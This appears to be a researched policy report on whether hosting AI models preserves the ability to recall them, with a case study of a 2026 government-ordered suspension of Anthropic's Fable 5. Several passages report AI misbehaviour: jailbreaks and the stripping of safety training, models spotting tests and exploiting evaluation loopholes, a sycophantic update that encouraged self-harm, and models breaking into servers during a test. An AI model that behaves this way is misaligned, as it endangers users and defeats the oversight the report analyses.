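# Does hosting AI models instead of releasing them buy safety time, or mainly commercial advantage?

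## What hosted custody is and how to count the time it buys

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it again, or train it further to change its behavior, while people without a copy depend on someone who has one.

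Companies that build capable models let the public use them in two main ways. Under hosted custody, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work like this. The other way is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Journalists often call such models "open source", although the developer usually keeps the training data or much of the code private, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes. This distinction hardly matters for control, since the weights are enough to run and change the model.

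Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing it openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes staged releases, access for vetted researchers, and downloads for approved users only. These arrangements differ in how many people hold a copy, but once an outsider has the file, the developer can't withdraw it without that outsider's cooperation.

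Recall means restricting, rolling back or switching off a model after its deployment. Developers can do this with a hosted model because every request passes through machines they control. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from blocking particular users or capping outputs per hour to removing the model from the market. It excludes open models because the same restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

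Two OpenAI models show how hosting a model differs from releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were then downloading from the repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, people could still run the copies they already had.

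Repairs have the same problem as withdrawals. Tse and colleagues observe that a host can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users can also remove an open-weight model's original safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A developer that hosts a model can therefore publish it later, but cannot go back to hosting once it has published.

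### The claim and the two replies

The safety case for hosting is that, because of this asymmetry, it preserves the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement the company published in July 2026 that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

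This matters only if the tests that developers run before release miss some mistakes, and there are good reasons to expect that they will. O'Brien and colleagues point to dangers that appear only when a model interacts with real users and other software, and to abilities that a model gains after launch, when people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Testing has also become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after deployment.

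Hardly anyone in the debate denies that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as a reason for countries to work together on open-weight misuse. Z.AI, which publishes its own weights, accepts it too. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, places himself firmly in the open-weights camp, but in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. People disagree about the value of being able to reverse a decision, which hosting preserves.

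One reply is that the chance to recall a model is worth little, because equivalent models soon make the recall pointless. Jeremy Howard made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), against proposals to license the development of advanced models. He argued that weights are just numbers and trivially easy to copy, and that people who want a powerful model badly enough will get it through bribery, blackmail or theft. Organisations with scruples can train their own for what he estimated at around $100 million, well within the budget of most governments and large companies. He concluded that the attempt at control is "pointless and ineffective". He also warned that whoever keeps full access to a very powerful model while everyone else gets a narrow service holds a dangerous amount of power.

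Howard shows that developers will eventually lose control, but not when. The safety case for hosting does not require permanent control. If control lasts a year and the developer can notice a harm and act within a month, hosting could prevent eleven months of harm. If control lasts only two weeks, Howard is right for most purposes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, though the gap changes and an open-weight rival is only one kind of equivalent to a hosted model. Amodei concedes that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

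The other reply questions the companies' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see the scrutiny of open-weight models as possible regulatory capture, in which rules made in the name of safety entrench the largest firms. Sacks widened the charge in a September 2026 post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces with approval. He told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He wrote that their companies face heavy liability if a product enables a serious cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models.

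Amodei denies the protectionist motive, and nobody outside can settle what he intends. But motive matters less here than it seems to, because a company that keeps its weights for the revenue may still be able to switch off a bad model. Sacks's point about liability gives it a selfish reason to do so. Motive does matter when the company decides whether to switch the model off. A firm that earns money from a model may take longer to believe the evidence against it, and the harm continues while it hesitates. We can count that delay whatever caused it.

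### Where the parties stand

In July 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the performance of the leading American systems, and American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the letter. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models.

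So the business model predicts the public stance rather badly. OpenAI sells hosted access, publishes an open-weight model, signed the letter, and had spent the same month warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. (A signature is cheap, of course, and a company can sign a letter about other people's models without changing what it does with its own.)

The parties disagree less about policy than their dispute suggests. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release that crosses certain danger thresholds, and would set them lower for open weights than for hosted models because the host's controls reduce some of the risk. Özcan and colleagues would tie the degree of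 openness to demonstrated safety. Buytaert would allow publication by default, unless there is clear evidence that release makes catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country or channel. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. In 2024, the American telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act.

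They differ mostly over the burden of proof, and over an empirical guess about substitution. Buytaert turns Howard's objection into a test by requiring that blocking not merely shift access. Tse and colleagues use a related idea, marginal risk: an open model adds little danger if it only reproduces what people can already get easily elsewhere. This reasoning can make one more open release look harmless and one more recall look useless. Its weakness in both cases is that what is available elsewhere depends on other developers' decisions, and each developer can cite the others to justify its own. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

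### Recall, head start, monitoring

Arguments for hosting often treat separate benefits as one. For example, Axios, summarizing Amodei's view, wrote in a single sentence that a developer that publishes weights loses the ability to revoke access, update guardrails and prevent misuse. These abilities work on different timetables and fail for different reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

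The claim centres on the ability to recall a model after it causes harm. The value of a recall depends on three quantities. The recall time, D, is the number of months from a model's release until a recall takes effect, including the time the developer needs to notice the harm and decide. The replacement lag, L, is the number of months from the release until a comparably capable model is available outside the developer's control. The substitution share, s, depends on what users do after the recall. It is the fraction of the recalled model's harm that would happen anyway through a replacement, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

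A head start for defenders does not depend on recall. It lets hospitals, software maintainers or governments prepare for a new capability before everyone has it. Whether the head start is long enough depends on how L compares with the adaptation time, A, which is the number of months they need to prepare. If L is 5 and A is 12, the defenders have had less than half the time they need when the capability escapes. Amodei's own example is worse. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case.

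Hosting alone does not give defenders this lead, either. If a developer opens a hosted model to all customers on launch day, attackers and defenders get access at the same time, and defenders gain only to the extent that safeguards hold attackers back. To give defenders a head start, the developer must give them access first, which an open-weight developer can also do. Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came out last. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but Z.AI permanently lost the ability to recall the model once it released the weights.

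Custody sometimes hinders defenders. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial provider's model in its response but ran into that provider's safety guardrails. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The incident shows that restrictions aimed at attackers can also hinder people responding to an attack, though one case doesn't establish how often this happens.

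A host can also monitor its users. It can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, and close a single account without cutting off other users. This reduces harm every month without a recall, and it shortens D because the developer notices trouble sooner. Publishing the weights ends this monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers can still infer some patterns of misuse from abuse on comparable hosted systems, which means they get part of their early warning from closed companies.

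Even when a provider hosts a model, it sees little of what customers finally do with the outputs, according to Tse and colleagues. Hosted models can also lose their guardrails. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service. Because the developer keeps custody of the model, it can respond to a customer who does this, if it notices.

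### A measure of harm averted

The value of a recall depends on a few quantities, which can be combined in one expression. This measure is original to this report and has no support in the literature. It covers only recall, not the head start or the monitoring.

Suppose a model does harm at a steady rate of h a month, and count over a horizon of H months from its release. Suppose first that the recall comes before any replacement exists, so that D is less than L. Between month D and month L the recall stops all the harm, which saves L − D months of it. From month L onward a replacement supplies the fraction s, so the recall saves only the remaining 1 − s of each month until H. The harm averted is

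h × [(L − D) + (1 − s)(H − L)].

If the recall comes after the replacement, so that D is greater than L, there is no clean interval. The recall saves the fraction 1 − s from month D to the end:

h × (1 − s)(H − D).

If D and L are equal, the two expressions agree. An open-weight release scores zero, since its recall never comes.

In the table, h = 1 and H = 24, so a model that isn't recalled does 24 units of harm over two years. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the cases differ, and none are estimates.

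| Type of harm | D | L | s | Harm averted, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Slow-onset harm | 18 | 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Misaligned disposition | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 21.1 |

In the misuse case, the developer acts within a month and has four months before an equivalent model appears. Those four months yield 4 units. The next nineteen months yield only 1.9 units, because people who want to do damage have a strong reason to switch to the replacement, so s is high.

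Slow-onset harm builds up through long or widespread use, as emotional dependence on a chatbot might. In this case the developer notices it only in month 18, long after rivals have caught up. When the developer recalls the model, some users move to a rival and others stop, so s is moderate. But only six months remain, and the recall saves 0.6 of each month.

A misaligned disposition is a model's lasting tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend. If the fault is specific to that model, a rival's product might not share it, and switching the model off removes nearly all the harm. This result depends on the low value of s, which is an assumption. A replacement trained on the faulty model's outputs might inherit the fault. D = 1 is also optimistic, because a model that behaves well under observation could take much longer to catch.

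When D is less than L, the harm averted can be rewritten as h × [(H − D) − s(H − L)], which is all the harm the recall could have prevented minus the harm that substitution restores. The replacement lag L therefore matters only in proportion to s. Raising L from 2 months to 12, with the other numbers unchanged, increases the harm averted from 3.2 to 12.2 in the misuse case, but only from 20.8 to 21.8 in the misaligned disposition case. For slow-onset harm it stays at 3.6, because the recall comes after the replacement either way. Detecting that harm in month 9 instead of month 18 would raise the figure to 9.

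Much of the public argument is about how quickly open models and foreign rivals catch up. On these numbers, that speed largely determines how useful recall is against misuse, but it makes almost no difference in the other two cases. Howard's objection may therefore be strong against one safety argument for hosting but weak against another, even though both use the same words.

The measure does not work for harms that happen all at once instead of building up month by month. A recall is worth nothing if an irreversible event happens before D. If somebody uses a model in its second week to start an epidemic, switching the model off at the end of the month does not recover any of the 5.9 units. If h is instead read as a monthly chance of disaster, the expression gives a rough count of the risk that a recall removes after D. It still includes no benefit for the period before D, which may be the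 period that matters for the worst harms. Prevention in that period has to come from testing, staged access and safeguards that are in place on the first day.

The measure also has smaller faults. It treats a replacement as arriving all at once and causing at most as much harm as the original. An open-weight replacement without working safeguards could cause more, so a recall that drives users towards it might increase harm overall. No value of s between 0 and 1 can represent that. The measure also leaves out the model's benefits, which the recall ends along with the harm. Finally, it treats s as fixed, although s would fall if other developers recalled their models too.

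### The value of waiting for information

Economists worked out the general logic behind the claim by thinking about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between developing a natural area, which can't be undone, and preserving it, which leaves development open for later. If information about the area's worth will arrive before that later decision, preservation has a value beyond its expected benefits, because the owner can use what he learns. They called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a closely related result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Neither result depends on a dislike of risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about averages should give up some benefit to keep the reversible choice.

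Publishing weights resembles development, and hosting resembles preservation. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. To use invented numbers again, suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 10 per cent chance of causing 60 units of damage. Publishing it is worth 9 − 6 = 3 on average. If a host would discover the problem after 6 units of damage and could prevent the other 54, hosting is worth 9 − 0.6 = 8.4 on average. The extra 5.4 comes from being able to act on later information.

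This holds only if the developer can still act on what it learns and acting changes the outcome. If replacements would cause nine tenths of the remaining damage anyway, switching off the hosted model stops only 5.4 of the 54 units. Hosting is then worth 3.54, and its advantage over publication falls from 5.4 to 0.54.

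## How a hosted model is withdrawn, and what happened when one was

Engineering need not take up much of the recall time D. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, adapted from how computer-security teams respond to incidents: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. They include the decision to act in execution, but it should be a separate stage, because different people often make the decision and carry it out, and the two tasks can take very different lengths of time.

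### The steps, and what slows each one

Preparation happens mostly before release, so it adds nothing to D directly, but the developer has to do whatever it neglected during the emergency. The developer works out which harms are plausible and chooses what evidence would trigger a response. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Evidence of that would trigger an emergency meeting, where the developer might decide to restrict the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model. The developer also needs contracts that let it interrupt service, because promising customers a minimum level of uptime gives it a reason to keep a dangerous model running. It also needs fallback arrangements for customers such as emergency services, and terms that bind any partner with its own access to the weights.

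Then somebody has to notice the problem. The developer can rerun its safety tests on the live model, scan what users ask and what the model answers, and take reports from outside researchers, customers and the press. Staff sort the real incidents from authorised tests and false alarms. A popular model produces far more data than people can read, so the developer needs automatic alerts. Staff stop taking these seriously if they go off too easily, but making them less sensitive means missing some incidents. Patient attackers can also spread their work over a long period so that no single request stands out. Some harms never look like an incident, and O'Brien and colleagues are unsure whether a recall would work against them.

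The decision is harder to speed up because a recall costs the developer revenue, breaks products that customers have built on the model, and may send those customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may hesitate if it expects open models to catch up soon and make the recall pointless. A short replacement lag L can therefore lengthen D, so the two are not quite independent.

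One remedy is to let more people stop the system. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause the work. O'Brien and colleagues apply the same idea in an invented incident, in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight. An automatic limit cuts off all but the essential customers. By five in the morning, the analysts have concluded that someone has hacked the system, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down without asking them, because the response plan allows it.

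A developer can restrict a hosted model without switching it off. At the mild end, it can ban a user or group, or admit only approved customers. It can also cap the number of prompts per hour or forbid high-stakes uses. It can weaken the model by filtering its answers, shortening the amount of text it handles at once, or cutting its access to tools such as web browsing. A shutdown can also vary in severity. The developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines, destroy the model, or bar it from returning until independent reviewers approve. The milder measures do less damage to customers, but several require the developer to know who its customers are. Fixing the underlying fault takes longer than containing it, because the developer may have to retrain the model and check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

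Nearly all of these measures depend on hosting. An hourly cap, for example, requires someone to count the prompts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that their framework does not apply to open models.

Recovery comes after D has ended. The developer repairs the model, has outsiders test it, notifies customers, and works out why nobody caught the fault earlier. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Recovery still affects the next recall, because a company that expects to spend months getting permission to relaunch will take longer to decide to switch a model off.

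### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use such models for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 to all its customers from the first day (AWS, 2026).

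| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
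| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS tells its customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have reached an impasse |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
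| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had a call with White House officials scheduled for 11 June on another subject. Without that call, the matter might have stayed between the two companies. Jassy mentioned the finding, and the officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

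The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail to block them. It led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a Politico report, describes how senior officials then spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Digital Today, drawing on the same report, adds that Amodei came to the phone only after about an hour and a quarter. One official said the government had turned to export controls "after begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic, however, told Axios that the company received a call at 1 pm on 12 June, with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning discussing a flaw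 and mentioned national security only at 1 pm, though they would still differ on who wasted the time.

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone. O'Brien and colleagues would call the order a restriction on a group of users, but it became a full market removal because the host didn't know enough about its users to apply it. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

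Anthropic could not complete the recall alone, because Amazon also sells Claude models through Bedrock, a service that runs on Amazon's own infrastructure. Amazon had to cut off access there itself. Its notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), covers all users in all regions. Customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry evidently lost access too, since Anthropic later promised to re-enable it there. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

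### The reason, the objection and who decided

The government cited national security, specifically the fear that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, but did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law, which allows it to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to close a model to every foreign national. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because the law's drafters did not have publicly accessible AI systems in mind, least of all those available only through an API.

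The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this with the company (Fortune, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the decision-making began before the release and took longer than the three days that followed it.

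Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that other public models could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and that nobody had shown it a case in which a jailbreak had led to harm. It also said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

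The company later tested its claim. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. The company had a stake in the results, but some outsiders agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from rival companies had the same problem.

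Officials answered that those models had not passed the threshold set by Mythos. They had a point, since a gap in safeguards matters more when the model can do more damage. But according to Anthropic, the reported technique did not give access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this finding, although a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and it may know more than it has said.

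Lutnick made the decision at President Trump's direction. Anthropic could have recalled the model but declined to, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Hosting therefore preserved the option to withdraw Fable 5, but the government exercised it rather than Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European politicians described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

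### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic went to Washington hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, judged the company's changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more of users' harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still fall short of what an agency demands, but it is hard to tell from these accounts how much the new classifier improved security rather than relations with the government.

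Access returned gradually. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This was the approved-customer list from O'Brien and colleagues, used here as a step in restoring access. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

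Anthropic had complained that the industry had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is, which left companies unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act. In a follow-up post, it proposed a scale from 0 to 4. The rating adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero.

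The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would rate zero. Anthropic, which had just lost its best product for nearly three weeks, thus proposed a scale on which the recall looks unjustified. That doesn't make the scale wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds before an emergency, and doing so could save days of argument next time. But the zero rule has the same weakness as marginal risk, which is that the same jailbreak scores lower as widely available models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered the flaw before then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today.

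### Whether a free equivalent appeared in the meantime

While Fable 5 was offline, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used in its response to a break-in. The release came within days of the order, on 13 or 16 June (sources differ). Government testers put GLM-5.2's cyber skill near that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, so it was not a free substitute for Fable 5 in the area that worried the government.

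However, the specific behavior in the Amazon report was available from other models before GLM-5.2. Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, was one of the models that reproduced all of it in Anthropic's tests. Because a replacement for this narrow ability existed before Fable 5 did, the substitution share s in the measure of harm averted was close to 1, and recalling Fable 5 to suppress the ability averted almost no harm.

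The recall also removed access to the much greater abilities behind the safeguards. GLM-5.2 did not have those abilities, so the recall would have prevented any harm that depended on them for the roughly nineteen days that Fable 5 was offline. However, nobody has publicly shown that the bypass gave access to them. The dispute over whether a free equivalent existed is therefore partly about which ability the government was trying to take away. L differs for each of a model's abilities, so a single date for "the" equivalent can overstate or understate it.

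### Attempts to withdraw open weights

Developers of open-weight models have also tried to withdraw them. There is less public information about these attempts than about Fable 5, but the outcomes are similar.

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later. The team said it had missed a required test for toxic outputs. People had already downloaded the model, and copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Software that fetched the model from that address stopped working, but its users could switch to copies that other people hosted.

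Google only partly withdrew Gemma, its family of open-weight models, in November 2025. It removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models without installing anything, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her. Google continued to offer Gemma to developers through its API, and the weights remained available to download.

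In each case the developer controlled a place where people could get the model, and closed it. Casual users may give up if they have to search for a copy, and Google's step probably stopped most people who would have asked Gemma factual questions in a browser. But closing access this way doesn't stop anyone who already has the file or is willing to look for it, which probably includes most people with a harmful purpose.

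O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reach open models running at large scale. Most big deployments run on computers owned by a few cloud companies, which could help detect a harmful deployment, identify who is responsible, and shut it down. This would be slower than an ordinary recall because the cloud company would first have to discover which model its customer is running. It also would not affect anyone with suitable hardware at home or in a country whose providers refuse to help. Still, some services built on open models could be shut down even though the weights themselves cannot be withdrawn.

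### How much of the recall time is technical

D for Fable 5 was about three and a half days, or a little over a tenth of a month. Amazon's researchers noticed the bypass within two days, and the government took roughly one more to decide. Access ended less than five hours after the order arrived, and phone calls between Amodei and Lutnick took up some of that time. Even if all of that time counts as technical work, it was about 6 per cent of D.

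The fault in Fable 5 was unusually likely to be noticed. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models, so it had skilled staff testing Fable 5 for this kind of fault from the start. The government also acted on a demonstration, without waiting for real harm. O'Brien and colleagues mention two earlier recalls that were about as quick. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic outputs, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Both faults were obvious, and neither model had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more of their customers' software relies on it.

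Quick recalls like these are therefore a poor guide to D in general. A fault that outsiders can demonstrate in an afternoon tends to produce a recall within days, but one that appears only after months of ordinary use has a D of months, however fast the developer can switch the model off. In the invented example of slow-onset harm, where D was 18 months, five hours of technical work would be less than 0.05% of the total.

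The technical share grows if the developer keeps the model running while it prepares a repair. Anthropic thought that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, so if the choice had been its own, it would presumably have kept Fable 5 running while it improved the classifiers. Training the new classifier, satisfying the agencies and restoring access took until 1 July. If the model had stayed online throughout, D would have been about three weeks, some of it spent on engineering and some on negotiation. Switching the model off before repairing it cut D to three and a half days but made the product unavailable for nearly three weeks.

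## How soon an equivalent model exists outside the developer's control

A three-day recall finishes before almost any replacement appears, unless one already exists, but a six-month recall may not. Researchers estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones (the usual name for models in hosted custody) by three to ten months. Their estimates differ partly because the replacement lag L varies by ability. Much of the remaining difference comes from how they choose their tests and count the months.

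### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a test score and count the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, came out on 20 January 2025 and matched several of o1-preview's test scores. The lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

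Nobody can calculate the lag until the open model arrives, so every measured lag describes the past. The 4.3 months refer to a lead that ended in January 2025. A developer considering a recall needs to know how many months it will take somebody to match the model it is running now. The best anyone can do is assume that the next gap will last about as long as recent ones did.

That assumption is weakest after a large jump. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI cautions that the lags it measured on earlier models do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

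A model that has not yet been matched still gives a lower bound on the lag. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing centre CAISI compared that open-weight model with Mythos Preview on a set of difficult hacking challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent and Mythos Preview 66 per cent. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out in June, so the lag for Mythos Preview was already about two months and still growing.

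Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets a different number from the same releases by using another method. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not yet significantly better. The lag is the time from that earlier date to the day being measured.

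Suppose closed model A comes out in January, a clearly better closed model B comes out in April, and an open model that matches A appears in June. The subtraction method gives a lag of five months for A. Epoch's daily method gives two months, because no closed model was clearly better than A until April, and the figure then grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. For a recall of A, five months is right, because no open model could replace A before June. Epoch's figure measures how dated open models are at a given moment, and it can understate L for a closed model that stayed at the top for long.

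The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these runs. This rule gives an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's would give six. The looser rule suits someone asking whether an open model might already be as good, but a developer who relies on it will tend to think an equivalent model exists before one does.

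### What the estimates are

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the gap between the closed and open frontiers since January 2023 across all the index scores both had reached. It reported a gap of about three months (3.5 in the detailed calculation), with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well inside that interval and comes from a different method, so the two estimates are poor evidence that the gap has widened.

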